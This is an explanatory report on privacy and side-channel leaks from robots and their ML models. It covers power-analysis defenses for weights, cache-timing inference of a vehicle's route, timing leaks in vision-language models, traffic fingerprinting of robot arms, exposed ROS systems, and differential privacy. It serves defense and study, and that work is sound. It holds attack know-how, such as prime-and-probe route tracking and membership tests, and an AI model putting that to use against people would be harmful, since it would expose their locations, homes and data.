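Shuffling randomizes the order of the multiplications each time the network runs. If a layer has 100 multiplications that can take place in any order, the multiplication for a particular weight happens at a given moment in only 1% of traces. Its correlation at that moment falls to about a hundredth, and the number of traces needed rises by a factor of about 10,000. An attacker who adds up the signal over all 100 moments can reduce that factor to about 100, so a weight that normally takes 300,000 traces would still take about 30 million.

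Masking hides each weight by splitting it into random parts. To multiply an input of 3 by a weight of 5, the chip might draw the random number 8 and split the weight into 8 and −3. It calculates 24 and −9 separately, which add up to the correct answer, 15. The next time, it splits the weight differently, so neither part on its own has a consistent relationship with the weight. The chip has to keep the parts separate for as long as possible. This is difficult for a ReLU, whose output depends on whether the whole sum is positive.

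Even this simple version doubles the number of multiplications and needs a constant supply of random numbers. Batina and colleagues expect masking to slow a network substantially, and Horvath and colleagues warn that the delay may be unacceptable in real-time systems, but neither group measured the slowdown.

Horvath and colleagues also suggest a change with less overhead for networks with 16-bit weights. The chip could start each sum with the neuron's bias instead of adding it at the end. It would still leak information, but the attacker would have to guess the bias and the first weight together, which raises the number of guesses from about 35,000 to over a billion.

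Metal shielding doesn't slow the neural network, and Horvath and colleagues expect it to stop attacks carried out from a distance. However, the robot's owner can remove the shielding with a screwdriver.

### Protecting an accelerator already on sale

Manufacturers can't add masking or shuffling to every chip. Kurian, Dubey and colleagues (2026) explain in *No TPU Left Behind* that masking generally requires hardware changes, while shuffling assumes a chip that does its multiplications in sequence. The Edge TPU does many multiplications at once and accepts only a fixed set of operations, so the team changed the model instead.

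One defense trains several versions of each protected layer, with different weights but nearly the same function. Training picks one version of each layer at random for every batch of examples, so that any combination works, and rewards differences between versions. The network also chooses versions at random when it runs, so an attacker who combines many traces is no longer measuring one fixed set of weights.

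The Edge TPU can't skip unused versions. For a layer of image filters, it calculates every version, multiplies the chosen result by 1 and the others by 0, and adds the products. This makes the protection slow, as the table shows.

| Model | Protection | Running time | Model size | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small digit classifier | Two versions of both layers | 2.2 → 7.5 ms | 2.3 times larger | 96.6% → 97.2% |
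| Small image classifier | Two versions of all convolutional and dense layers | 2.2 → 5.7 ms | 2.1 times larger | 72.4% → 71.9% |
| EfficientNet for the Edge TPU | Three versions of the first two layers | 19.5 → 62.0 ms | 4% larger | 87.4% → 87.1% |

The largest slowdown was by a factor of 5.6, for the digit classifier with six versions of each layer, and the largest drop in accuracy was 1.3 percentage points. Protecting only two layers of EfficientNet adds 42.5 milliseconds of delay. A delivery robot moving at 1.5 metres per second covers about 6 centimetres in that time, and a car moving at 20 metres per second covers 85 centimetres. The network's frame rate would also fall from about 51 frames per second to 16, too slow to process every frame from an ordinary 30-frame-per-second camera.

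Kurian and colleagues measured the leak by comparing traces for one fixed input with traces for random inputs. This comparison gives a *t*-score, and researchers usually treat a score above 4.5 as evidence of a leak. With two versions, the score for the digit classifier's second layer fell from 312 to 101, but the first layer's score barely changed, from 155 to 152. They attribute the first layer's small change to the input, which the method doesn't hide. In EfficientNet, the scores for the first two layers fell by 71% and 49%.

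A stronger setting, with eight very different versions, lowered the *t*-scores of the digit classifier to 42 for the first layer and close to 4.5 for the second. But this test used 20,000 traces instead of 100,000, and a *t*-score grows with the square root of the number of traces. With 100,000, the same leak would give scores of about 94 and 10, so the real improvement is smaller than the drop in raw scores.

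These scores don't measure how many traces an attacker would need to recover a weight. The attacker also needs only one version of each layer to build a working copy, because any combination of versions works.

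## Inferring a robot's location, surroundings and activity

Protecting a model's weights doesn't hide where a robot is or what it is doing. Perception software often does more computation when a robot's surroundings are harder to interpret, so an observer who can measure that computation learns something about the scene. Developers design software this way to save processor time and battery power. For example, a robot in a straight, familiar corridor needs little calculation to estimate its position.

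A car takes a particular turn only once, so an attacker can't record it a million times, as they could record the calculation that reveals a model's weight. They can instead combine measurements from a whole journey or task.

### How turns change the workload

In *Stealthy Tracking of Autonomous Vehicles with Cache Side Channels*, Luo, Myers and Suh (2020) inferred a vehicle's route from the workload of its localization software. The software used adaptive Monte Carlo localization (AMCL), which represents each guess of the vehicle's position as a particle.

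AMCL divides the map into bins and counts how many contain particles. When the vehicle's position is clear, the particles crowd into a few bins. When it is uncertain, they spread over many bins, and the software adds particles to cover them properly. The number of particles is

*N* = ((*k* − 1) / 2ε) · (1 − 2/(9(*k* − 1)) + *z*√(2/(9(*k* − 1))))³

Here *k* is the number of occupied bins, and ε is the largest statistical error the developer will accept in the cloud. *z* depends on how certain the developer wants to be that the error stays within ε. For 99% certainty (*z* = 2.33) and an ε of 0.05, 10 occupied bins require about 220 particles and 100 require about 1,350.

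In a simulation, Luo and colleagues saw the number of particles rise when the vehicle turned. The software nearly always used either the minimum or the maximum number allowed (500 and 16,000 in one test), so an attacker only has to distinguish a low count from a high one.

### From cache timings to a route

The attacker's program runs on the vehicle's computer without special privileges and can't read the sensors or the position. It uses the prime and probe method, timing reads of its own data to estimate how much of the cache the localization software is using. Processing 16,000 particles uses more memory than processing 500, so it pushes more of the attacker's data out of the cache. A classifier trained on earlier journeys labels the timings "low" or "high". In one series of about 1,000 labels, its errors were equivalent to about 35 wrong labels.

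The attacker then compares the series with series from known routes. Suppose a delivery robot has three possible routes. Each letter below covers ten seconds, with H for high and L for low.

| Series | Labels | Differences from the observed series |
|---|---|---|
| Observed | L H L L H H | – |
| Route A | L H L L H L | 1 |
| Route B | L L H L L L | 4 |
| Route C | L H L H L L | 3 |

Route A is the best match. Luo and colleagues used a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, instead of counting differences.

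The researchers first tested the attack on a simulated Jackal, a small wheeled robot, which drove seven routes through a maze 20 times each. They then replayed laser and motion recordings from a Nissan Leaf in Oxford on a laboratory computer. The recordings all covered the same 10-kilometre route, which they divided into seven segments, giving 126 sequences. The table shows how often the classifier chose the right route or segment.

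| Test | With the true particle counts | From the cache of a single core | From the cache all cores share | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seven routes in a simulated maze | 88.6% | 81.4% | 75.0% | 14.3% |
| Seven road segments in Oxford | 79.4% | 74.6% | 73.0% | 14.3% |

*Safeguarding connected autonomous vehicle communication* (2025), a review, gives 81% as the accuracy on the Oxford data, but that figure comes from the maze.

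On the Oxford data, most errors would have occurred even with perfect knowledge of the particle counts, because some segments produced similar series of counts. Better cache measurements would therefore improve accuracy by only about five or six percentage points. The attack through the shared cache is more realistic because the two programs don't have to run on the same core, and it identified only two fewer sequences than the same-core attack.

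An attacker who knows where a journey started can also estimate where the vehicle is now. In the same maze, divided into a 16-by-16 grid of cells, estimates from the shared cache were off by 3.2 cells on average, and 70% were within three cells of the true position. Random guesses were off by six cells on average, and 20% were within three. Luo and colleagues tested this only in simulation.

### What the attacker must already know

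The attack picks a route from a list, so it can't track a vehicle through an unknown town. The attacker needs a map, the candidate routes, and details of the vehicle's hardware and software. Training the classifiers requires measurements from the area, which the attacker might collect by driving another vehicle there. The attacker must also get a program onto the vehicle, perhaps through a third-party application, and have a way to send out the results.

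These conditions are easier to meet for a robot that serves the same few streets every day than for a private car. Even then, a route and its mirror image can produce the same series of particle counts, because the count doesn't distinguish left turns from right turns. Long motorway routes can also look alike, because the count may stay at its minimum throughout.

The Oxford result doesn't show how well the attack would work with hundreds of possible routes. The classifier also had information about how long each sequence lasted, so some of its accuracy may come from the length of a segment rather than its turns. If the vehicle took a route that wasn't on the list, the classifier would still assign it to one that was.

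Other software on the vehicle could also disturb the cache, and the attacker would have to train the classifiers to cope with this interference. The leak also depends on the localization method. Luo and colleagues point out that a Kalman filter, a common alternative that updates a single estimate, uses memory in much the same way whatever its inputs. However, they expect adaptive methods to become more common as vehicles combine more sensors, and suggest that some object detectors could leak information about a scene in the same way.

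### Image shape in vision-language models

The running time of some vision-language models reveals the shape of a picture. Older models shrink every picture to the same small square. Many newer ones preserve more detail by cutting the picture into a grid of tiles that suits its shape, then adding a small copy of the whole picture. For a grid of *m* by *n* tiles, the model processes

*m* × *n* + 1

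images. A picture twice as tall as it is wide might use a 1 by 2 grid, which gives three images, while a square picture uses a 2 by 2 grid, which gives five.

*Shape and Substance* (Hadad and Guri, 2026) measured the effect with LLaVA-NeXT on a desktop computer with an Intel processor. Square pictures took about 110 seconds, and pictures with proportions of 1:2 or 2:1 took about 48. Because the two groups of times didn't overlap, an ordinary program timing how long the processor stayed busy could always identify the square pictures, although it couldn't tell tall pictures from wide ones.

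The difference appeared with more than one model and processor. On an AMD processor, the times were 29 and 18 seconds. Another model, Qwen2-VL, took about 60% longer for square pictures. But LLaVA v1.5, which uses a fixed size, took nearly the same time for every shape.

Running time revealed little about what the pictures showed. For square pictures, it differed by less than 3% between a document and a dense pattern resembling an X-ray. Hadad and Guri therefore also counted cache misses, which occur when a processor doesn't find data in its cache and has to fetch it from main memory. The X-ray-like patterns caused about 17.9 billion misses and random noise caused 16.9 billion.

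With both measurements, a simple classifier sorted pictures into four types with 84% accuracy. Two types were tall and two were square, so an attacker who knew only the shape, from the running time, could guess the type correctly half the time. The baseline for the 84% is therefore 50% rather than the 25% expected from guessing among four types. The pictures were computer-generated patterns, so the result shows that the attack can separate dense pictures from sparse ones, but not that it can recognise a real X-ray.

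Counting cache misses requires more access than measuring timing. The attacker's program runs under the same user account as the model and reads the processor's performance counters, but Linux can block access to them. Hadad and Guri removed the restrictions on these counters to collect their data, but report that a common default setting would also allow the attack. The difference in misses disappeared on the AMD processor, which has a larger cache.

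Hadad and Guri didn't test a robot. A robot's camera normally produces frames of one shape, so the time taken to process a whole frame would reveal nothing about the view. The risk is greater if the robot crops each object and passes it to the model separately, because a standing person would produce a tall image and a parcel might produce a square one.

The text that a robot's language model reads or writes could reveal much more. In *I Know What You Said*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025) reconstructed the inputs and answers of language models running on local computers by observing cache activity, which required no special privileges. The reconstructed answers differed from the originals by an average of 5.2%, and the reconstructed inputs by 17.3%, measured by the edits needed to correct them. The study tested general language models, but a robot that writes its plans with a similar model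 could expose the name of the room it is about to enter.

### Movements in encrypted traffic

An observer on the network can infer which commands a controller is sending from the size, timing and direction of encrypted packets, without running a program on the robot.

*Can You Still See Me?* tested whether encrypted traffic reveals a robot's movements. It used a uArm Swift Pro, a small desktop arm designed to imitate a remotely controlled industrial robot. The arm moved along one, two or all three of its axes, which gave seven types of movement. A neural network identified the type from the traffic about 60% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing.

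The researchers then tested four warehouse tasks, each made up of several movements. The attack identified 97% of pushing and pulling tasks, 88% of packing tasks and 84% of pick-and-place tasks. Tasks were easier to identify than single movements, probably because a few errors matter less in a longer sequence.

Accuracy on single movements became almost perfect when the researchers delayed packets by 100 milliseconds or dropped some of them. They suggest that these conditions make the timing of the movements more distinctive. The improvement is surprising, because delays unrelated to a movement should make it harder to identify. The neural network relied most on packet time. If packet time partly reflected when the researchers recorded each movement, the neural network might have learned to recognise the recording rather than the movement. The near-perfect results need to be confirmed with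 separate recording sessions for training and testing.

*On the Feasibility of Fingerprinting Collaborative Robot Network Traffic* used a Kinova Gen3, a larger arm designed to work near people. Scripts made it pick up and place an object, pour water, turn on a switch or press a key. The researchers recorded each action 50 times, varying the speed, path and order of commands.

Methods designed to recognise websites from encrypted traffic did poorly. Two were about 70% accurate, and two that used deep learning were at most 29% accurate, when guessing would give 25%. These methods missed the timing of individual commands. A more accurate method found the commands by sliding a sample of traffic from a known command along each recording and marking where the two matched. Picking up and placing an object usually involves a gripper command, an arm movement and another gripper command, while pressing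 a key usually involves closing the gripper and then a quick tap. A classifier that used the number, length and spacing of the matches was 97% accurate.

This attacker has an identical robot to practise on and knows that the target performs only four actions. In a home, the arm might also wipe a table or open a curtain, and the classifier would have to distinguish these from the four actions. The tests also used a reliable wired network.

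### Household routines, cameras and cloud services

A robot's network traffic can reveal a household's habits even if it doesn't show exactly how the robot moves. *Investigating the Privacy Risk of Using Robot Vacuum Cleaners in Smart Environments* (2024) reports six packet sizes that appeared in all ten recordings of a scheduled cleaning. This signature was chosen because it fit those recordings, so it needs testing on new ones and on other traffic from the home. If it proves reliable, an observer could use it to learn when the vacuum runs. Gong and colleagues list household routines among the information such traffic can reveal.

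Video traffic can show where something is moving. Compressed video usually contains a complete picture from time to time and only the changes in between. If a car drives past a fixed camera, more of the picture changes and the packets get larger. A car close to the camera usually changes more of the picture than a distant one, so comparing packet sizes from several cameras can help locate the car.

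*Tracking without Seeing* (Yetim, Dong and colleagues, 2026) used encrypted traffic from four cameras to track a vehicle with an average error of 2.33 metres, about half the length of the smallest vehicle tracked. The video came from a driving simulator and the network was emulated. The method assumes one moving object, a mostly still background, and cameras that stay in the positions they had during training. When a robot moves, its whole view changes, which could hide a passing person's effect on the traffic. A parked robot that streams video is more like the cameras in the study.

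Robots that use language models in the cloud may also reveal their tasks through the pattern of requests. *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks* (2026) studied groups of software agents, not robots, and identified their task from encrypted traffic with about 85% accuracy, compared with 10% for guessing. Accuracy was still 54% to 59% without any information about packet sizes or data volume, so hiding packet sizes would not have been enough to conceal the task.

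None of these traffic studies recovered a model's weights or training data. An observer could learn that an arm was pouring water, but not which demonstrations it was trained on. A robot's activity can still be sensitive information, since a care robot's movements may reveal a patient's treatment and a warehouse robot's tasks may interest a competitor.

### Isolating the perception software

Luo and colleagues recommend running driving software and less trusted programs on separate hardware. This stops an entertainment app from measuring the localization software's cache use, but the second computer adds cost, weight and power consumption. They acknowledge that manufacturers have a financial reason to share hardware, and cite a commercial product that runs entertainment and driver assistance on the same processor.

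Dividing the cache between programs is cheaper than adding a computer, but each program gets less of it, and many of the stronger designs require new processors. Dividing the cache may also leave other signals exposed. Aaryan and Zhou (2026), in *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?*, explain that ordinary programs can often read a processor's temperature, power use and clock speed, even when the system isolates memory and processor cores. These readings can help identify which perception program is running. A manufacturer can't switch off the sensors, because vehicles need them to prevent overheating, but it can restrict which programs read them. Aaryan and Zhou's own measurements come from a workstation, so they don't show how much a production vehicle leaks.

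A robot could also hide its turns by always using the maximum number of particles. On straight roads, this would mean 32 times as many particles with limits of 500 and 16,000, or four times as many with the Nav2 defaults of 500 and 2,000. The robot must already be able to process the maximum in time, so the main drawbacks would be higher energy use and less processor time for other programs. An observer might still notice when the robot parked and stopped updating its position.

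### Processing every picture at the same size

A vision-language model can hide a picture's shape by always processing the maximum number of tiles. On Hadad and Guri's Intel computer, a tall picture would then take 111 seconds instead of 49. The alternative is to shrink every picture to one fixed size, as older models did. This is much faster but loses detail, so a robot might be unable to read the label on a medicine bottle.

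Processing pictures at a fixed size hides their shape but not the differences in cache misses between dense and sparse pictures. Hadad and Guri recommend blocking access to the performance counters to hide those differences. This has little effect on the robot's normal work, although developers may need the counters to find faults.

### Padding a robot's traffic

Padding adds meaningless data to packets so that their sizes reveal less. With the Kinova arm, rounding packet sizes up to multiples of 800 bytes added about 700% to the traffic, but the attack was still about 70% accurate. Rounding up to multiples of 1,000 bytes reduced accuracy to about 40%.

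The researchers also tried sending packets at a steady rate, with dummy packets when the robot had nothing to send. They kept the added delay within a set limit, such as one millisecond to match the arm's control system, which runs 1,000 times per second. If splitting a long packet into equal pieces would have taken too long, they used fewer, larger pieces, which still revealed something about its size. This method reduced accuracy to 31%, close to guessing, but it added 478 times the original traffic and left the total duration of each action visible.

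Whether this overhead is practical depends on how much data the robot normally sends. If a link carries 10 kilobytes per second, an extra 700% brings it to 80 kilobytes per second, which most networks can handle. An overhead of 478 times brings it to about 4.8 megabytes per second. A factory cable might handle that for one robot, but shared Wi-Fi probably could not handle it for a large fleet.

For the uArm, the researchers tried Tor, a network that sends traffic in equal-sized units through a chain of relays. The attack's success on the four warehouse tasks fell to between 45% and 51%, still well above the 25% expected from guessing. Packet times were irregular but under a second. A delay of nearly a second may be acceptable for an order to start cleaning, but a delivery robot moving at 1.5 metres per second would travel up to 1.5 metres before it received a command to stop.

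## Reducing leakage without impairing the robot

Padding traffic and fixing a detector's running time each close one channel, but they use extra bandwidth or add delay while the robot runs. These interface protections restrict what outsiders can observe. A manufacturer can also use training protection, which limits what the model learns about any one record so that less can leak.

Hiding an output doesn't prevent leakage if another channel carries the same information. A detector that returns only labels can still take longer on pictures with many confident boxes, so its running time partly reveals the hidden scores. Withholding OpenVLA's token probabilities would achieve little, because its final actions can be used to identify training steps more reliably than those probabilities can. The poses a localization service returns can reveal where a chair stands even if the service keeps its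 map secret.

Protection applied during training is harder to bypass. If a householder's recordings barely changed the model's weights, they also barely changed its scores, running time and power draw, because the recordings affect these only through the weights. But anyone who copies the weights still gets a working model, however carefully the developers trained it, so the weights need separate protection such as encrypted storage or masking. Training also does nothing to hide the robot's location, because its sensors are recording the street now. Hiding the location takes isolation or padding.

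### Full scores, rounded scores, labels and noise

In the earlier example, a detector gave a pedestrian a score of 0.84, and repeated training on the same frame would have raised it to 0.98. The table shows how much of that difference remains under four ways of reporting the detector's output. Any added noise has a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Answer | Model not trained on the frame | Model trained on the frame | What an attacker can still do |
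|---|---|---|---|
| Full scores | 0.84, 0.11, 0.04 | 0.98, 0.02, 0.01 | Compare the scores directly |
| Scores rounded to one decimal | 0.8, 0.1, 0.0 | 1.0, 0.0, 0.0 | Compare them, or alter the picture until a score jumps |
| Top label | Pedestrian | Pedestrian | Alter the picture until the label changes |
| Top score with added noise | Usually 0.74 to 0.94 | Usually 0.88 to 1.00 | Average the answers to repeated queries |

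Rounding to one decimal place hides almost nothing, because the gap between the two scores is 0.14, which is larger than the rounding step. Returning only the top label hides the most from a single query. Noise gives less protection than a single answer suggests, because an attacker can average 100 answers to reduce the error to about 0.01, far less than the gap. A service could add the same noise each time it receives the same picture, as TimeGuard does with delays, but an attacker could then submit copies shifted by a pixel and average the answers.

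Zhao and colleagues list query monitoring, limited access and altered outputs as measures a cloud provider can take, but warn that protecting a model can reduce the quality of the service. Lower quality may mean a few misfiled pictures on a photo-sorting website, but a robot that relies on the model's scores could brake at the wrong time.

### Why a robot needs accurate confidence

Scores are calibrated if they match how often the model is right. For example, about 80% of the boxes with a score of 0.8 should be correct. Three of the robot's tasks depend on calibrated scores.

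**Sensor fusion** combines evidence from different sensors. Suppose the camera's detector gives a shape a 0.55 chance of being a pedestrian and the lidar's detector gives it 0.30. If both start from even odds and make independent errors, the fusion software can multiply their odds:

(0.55 / 0.45) × (0.30 / 0.70) = 0.52

Odds of 0.52 equal a probability of 34%. If the camera's detector sends only the label "pedestrian", the fusion software has to use a typical accuracy, perhaps 90%. The odds then become 9 × 0.43 = 3.9, or a probability of 79%, and the robot stops even though the object is probably a shadow.

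A tracker follows an object from frame to frame. If it ignored scores below 0.80, it would keep following a pedestrian with a steady score of 0.84. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 would push that score below 0.80 in about a third of the frames, and the tracker might then treat one pedestrian as several.

Safe stopping often depends on very low scores. If hitting someone is 99 times as bad as stopping unnecessarily, the robot should brake whenever the probability of a pedestrian exceeds 1%. A score of 0.04 is well above that threshold, but it becomes 0.0 when rounded to one decimal place.

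Calibration doesn't remove the leak. One common method divides all the raw values by a constant, which makes an overconfident model's scores more moderate. Dividing by 2 reduces the gap between the top two raw values from 2 to 1 for the new frame and from 4 to 2 for the training frame, so the training frame's gap is still twice as large.

### Keeping full scores inside the robot

Most outsiders don't need the scores that the robot needs. A delivery robot can send full scores to its tracker and planner but only a status such as "waiting for a pedestrian" to a customer's app, without changing how it drives. This helps less when the robot uses a cloud provider's detector, because the provider can't withhold scores from an attacker's account without knowing which accounts belong to robots.

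Inside the robot, the message bus has to enforce the separation. ROS 2 has optional security features that give each program a key, a certificate and a list of topics it may use. *Investigating Security Threats in Multi-Tenant ROS 2 Systems* (Xia, Gao and Shi) points out that each permission covers a whole topic. The standard detection message contains both boxes and scores, so a display program that needs only the boxes receives the scores too. To withhold the scores, a developer has to publish a second topic without them.

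Programs that are allowed to read the full scores can still leak them. One might copy a score into a diagnostic message on an unprotected topic, and ROS 2 doesn't track where information goes after a program receives it. Xia and colleagues also found ways for a malicious program to escape its restrictions, which they demonstrated in simulations and reported to the ROS 2 developers. To revoke a permission, the operator must either wait for it to expire or update every program's security files and restart the programs, which could stop a whole warehouse fleet.

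Untrusted programs on the bus are a realistic concern, since 45 of the 54 open-source ROS 2 projects that Xia and colleagues examined used packages from outside developers. Access control is still worth turning on, because without it any program on the network can subscribe. The developer also has to check what each trusted program republishes and avoid connecting a protected ROS 2 system to the older ROS 1, which has no comparable protection.

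### Robots reachable from the internet

Some message buses are open to the whole internet. In *Scanning the Internet for ROS*, DeMarinis, Tellex and colleagues (2018) searched all IPv4 addresses for computers running ROS. With permission from a research group at a US university, they read camera images from the group's robot and moved it remotely.

In late 2023, Chen, Der and colleagues repeated the search three times for *Understanding the Internet-Wide Vulnerability Landscape for ROS-based Robotic Vehicles*. They found an average of 194 exposed systems per scan, compared with 123 about six years earlier. Cleaning robots, which the earlier scans had not found, accounted for 57 of the 194 and for most of the increase. The share on research institutions' networks fell from about 70% to 35%, so more of the exposed robots are probably in homes and businesses. Each scan found between 40 and 53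 systems that appeared to be physical robots and listed a camera among their sensors.

These counts are incomplete. Of the 381 systems that Chen and colleagues found, 240 appeared in only one scan, so more robots are exposed over a year than on any one day. They also scanned only for ROS 1. The security company Trend Micro spent a month scanning for DDS, the communication software underneath ROS 2, and found hundreds of publicly reachable services. DDS also runs in railways, airports and medical scanners, so that figure is not a count of robots.

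Chen and colleagues also set up 38 decoy systems and saw no malicious traffic aimed specifically at ROS. The decoys ran only from November to December 2023, so this is weak evidence about attackers today.

Faulty cloud accounts have exposed far more robots than open message buses. In February 2026, a software engineer building a remote control for his DJI vacuum found that his credentials also gave him access to the live cameras, microphones and maps of nearly 7,000 other vacuums in 24 countries, according to Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums*. DJI fixed the fault that month.

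Shark's vacuums had a similar fault. A researcher extracted a digital certificate from one of his vacuums and used it to control another. Within a day, he saw more than 1.5 million Shark serial numbers in one cloud region, though not all of those vacuums were necessarily vulnerable. Digital Trends' *An unpatched Shark vacuum flaw could put your smart home at risk* reported that no fix was available. However, Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reported that the researcher had recorded the fault as patched on 20 July 2026.

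Neither case involved a side channel. Someone who can watch a live camera does not need to infer what is in the room from cache timings. The same article from Modern Robotics & A.I. describes a new database of publicly disclosed flaws. Attackers could exploit 167 of its 255 robot flaws over a network without logging in, and only 127 of the 255 had a confirmed fix.

### A limit on every membership test

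Differential privacy is a guarantee, set during training, that limits how much any one record can change the resulting model. Training is partly random, so the same data can produce many different models. The guarantee concerns how likely each outcome is. *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* (2026) gives the standard definition. A training procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two training sets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record, and any set *S* of possible results,

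Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ *e*^ε · Pr[*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*] + δ

A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a small extra allowance, often 0.00001.

The limit on membership tests follows in one step. Suppose *D* contains a householder's recording and *D*′ does not, and let *S* be all the models for which some test would report that the recording was in the training set. The probability on the left is then the test's true-positive rate, and the one on the right is its false-positive rate:

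true-positive rate ≤ *e*^ε × false-positive rate + δ

The next table applies this formula with a δ of 0.00001.

| ε | *e*^ε | Most members a test can find at 1% false positives | Most it can find at 0.001% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 0.004% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 7.4% | 0.008% |
| 4 | 54.6 | 55% | 0.06% |
| 8 | 2,981 | No useful limit | 3.0% |

For an ε of 8 and a false-positive rate of 1%, the formula gives a limit of 2,981%. Applying the definition to the test's negative answers lowers the limit slightly, to 99.97%, which is still useless. Even the 3.0% limit in the last column is loose. At that column's false-positive rate, the likelihood-ratio attack found 2.2% of the members of an unprotected CIFAR-10 model, so an ε of 8 would not rule out a leak as large as an unprotected model's.

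The same limit applies when a householder suspects that their data was used for training. If δ is small enough to ignore, a positive result from a membership test can multiply the odds by at most *e*^ε. A 1% suspicion can therefore rise to at most 2.7% if ε is 1, but to 97% if ε is 8.

These are upper limits, and a real attack may fall well below them. But they hold for any attack on the finished model, including attacks not yet invented. *DataGuard* (2026) explains that any further analysis of a differentially private result has the same guarantee. Here the result is the model itself, so the limit covers its scores, running time and emissions, and it holds even against an attacker who has all the weights.

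The definition assumes that an attacker sees only the result of training. It doesn't cover someone who monitors the training computer or breaks into the server where the company keeps the original recordings.

### Frames, trajectories, people and households

The guarantee protects one record, so its value depends on what the developer counts as a record. *Rethinking Benchmarks for Differentially Private Image Classification* compares training sets that differ in one entry, while *Rethinking the Security of DP-SGD* (2026) compares sets that differ by one individual. These guarantees are very different for a robot that films the same living room every day, because the same person can appear in many entries.

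Suppose the record is a single frame, ε is 1, and a household contributed 20 frames. Removing each frame multiplies the limit by *e*, so the factor for all 20 is *e*²⁰, or about 485 million. Even an ε of 0.1 per frame adds up to a total ε of 20 for a household with 200 frames, which is less than seven seconds of video at 30 frames per second.

A trajectory is a better unit to protect when the dispute is about one demonstration. But if one worker recorded 50 demonstrations, the model could still learn how that worker turns a part. Protecting the person covers all 50, and is practical when the company knows who recorded each one. It is much harder with pedestrians in street recordings, because the company would have to recognise them to group their pictures, which creates a new privacy risk.

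For a home robot, the household is the most sensible unit. It covers visitors and rooms as well as residents, and the company can usually group recordings by customer account.

Larger units are harder to protect because there are fewer of them. A model trained on recordings from 100,000 homes changes little if any one home is left out. If five people recorded 200 demonstrations between them, hiding one person's contribution means hiding about a fifth of the data, and the robot may not learn the task.

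### What private training costs

The usual method is differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). Ordinary training calculates a gradient, the change to the weights that would reduce the model's errors on a batch of records. DP-SGD changes this in two ways:

- It calculates a separate gradient for each record and shortens any that exceeds a fixed length. If the maximum length is 1, a gradient of (3, 4), which has length 5, becomes (0.6, 0.8).
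- It adds random noise to the sum of the shortened gradients before changing the weights.

Shortening each record's gradient limits the influence of any one record, and adding noise hides what remains. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, averaging over a batch of 1,000 records reduces it to 0.001, but averaging over a batch of 10 reduces it only to 0.1. Developers therefore need a lot of data to get both privacy and accuracy. To protect whole households, they would combine each household's gradients before shortening them.

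Training with differential privacy can severely reduce accuracy. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (2026) reports a best accuracy of 56.4% for networks trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 using DP-SGD with ε = 1. The same type of network exceeds 95% without privacy protection. The paper's own method reaches 83.0% but, according to the paper, provides weaker protection than DP-SGD.

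CIFAR-10 tests only the classification of small images, so a developer can't use these figures to predict how much accuracy a detector or a robot policy would lose. A detector must also find small objects and place boxes around them, and a policy must complete whole tasks. A pedestrian detector that lost close to 39 percentage points would be unusable.

*Privacy Cost as Equity Input* (2026) cites evidence that the noise reduces accuracy most for underrepresented groups. In street recordings, those groups could include wheelchair users. A developer should test a private detector on them separately, because a small drop in average accuracy could hide a dangerous drop for such groups.

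Training also takes longer. *Towards Reliable and Generalizable Differentially Private Machine Learning (Extended Version)* (2025) reports that one pass through the data takes 10 to 30 times as long with DP-SGD. The finished model still runs at its usual speed, so unlike masking or padding, private training doesn't delay the robot's reactions.

Developers can recover some accuracy by training on public data first and using DP-SGD only for the private data, which the survey *Differential Privacy in Machine Learning* (2025) calls effective. This fits how developers already fine-tune VLAs. The guarantee then covers only the private demonstrations, and a few hundred may still be too few to train an accurate model.

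For most robots, it makes sense to try simpler measures before differentially private training. Ordinary measures against overfitting and a pretrained network reduced the share of CIFAR-10 training images that could be identified at a 0.1% false-positive rate from 10.3% to 0.5%. Differentially private training would need an ε of about 1.6 to guarantee the same limit. Neither the ordinary measures nor the changes that reduced leakage from VLAs, such as dropout, guarantee any protection against a better attack. Private training is worth its drawbacks when a company needs a guarantee that will hold for years, for example because it trains a model on video from inside people's homes.

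DP-SGD may also help when ε is too large for a useful privacy guarantee. *Preventing overfitting in deep learning using differential privacy* (2026) found that models trained with it fitted their training data much less closely than models trained without it, but had similar errors on new data. This removes some of the difference between errors on training data and new data that membership tests exploit.

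### Legal duties and standards

European law covers some of these leaks, mostly in general terms. The General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to protect personal data with security appropriate to the risk. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, says in its Opinion 28/2024 that a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if people are very unlikely to be able to extract that data from it, directly or through queries. A successful membership or inversion attack could therefore help show that data protection law still applies to a trained model.

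The EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to address confidentiality attacks, among other threats, where appropriate. Not every robot is a high-risk system, and these duties have not yet taken effect. From December 2027, the broader Cyber Resilience Act will require makers of most connected products sold in the EU to control access, protect data confidentiality and supply products with secure default settings. A robot whose message bus accepts any subscriber by default would probably not comply.

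ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, gained cybersecurity requirements in its 2025 revision, but they concern attacks that could make a robot unsafe, which a leak of training data normally would not do. None of these laws or standards sets a maximum ε or limits what running time may reveal.

### First protections for three deployments

The right starting point depends on who is likely to attack and which route takes them the least effort.

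| Deployment | Likely attacker | Cheapest route | First protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud perception service | A competitor with a customer account | Ordinary queries, using the answers to train a copy | Return only the detail each customer needs, and limit queries per verified customer |
| Warehouse fleet | A contractor, or a third-party package on a robot | Subscribing to unprotected topics | Keep the bus off the internet and turn on ROS 2's encryption and access control |
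| Home robot | A stranger with access to the manufacturer's cloud | An account or certificate that also opens other people's robots | Check on the server that each request comes from the robot's owner |

A cloud service should not restrict the scores it returns for every customer. A shop that counts visitors may need only labels, while a robot that fuses camera and lidar data needs calibrated scores. The provider can give robots full scores under a contract that identifies the operator.

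In a warehouse, access control protects the robots' positions and camera images as well as their scores. It doesn't stop someone on the network from recognising tasks in encrypted traffic. Padding is a reasonable second step if the tasks are commercially sensitive and the network has spare capacity, as long as it never delays the stop command.

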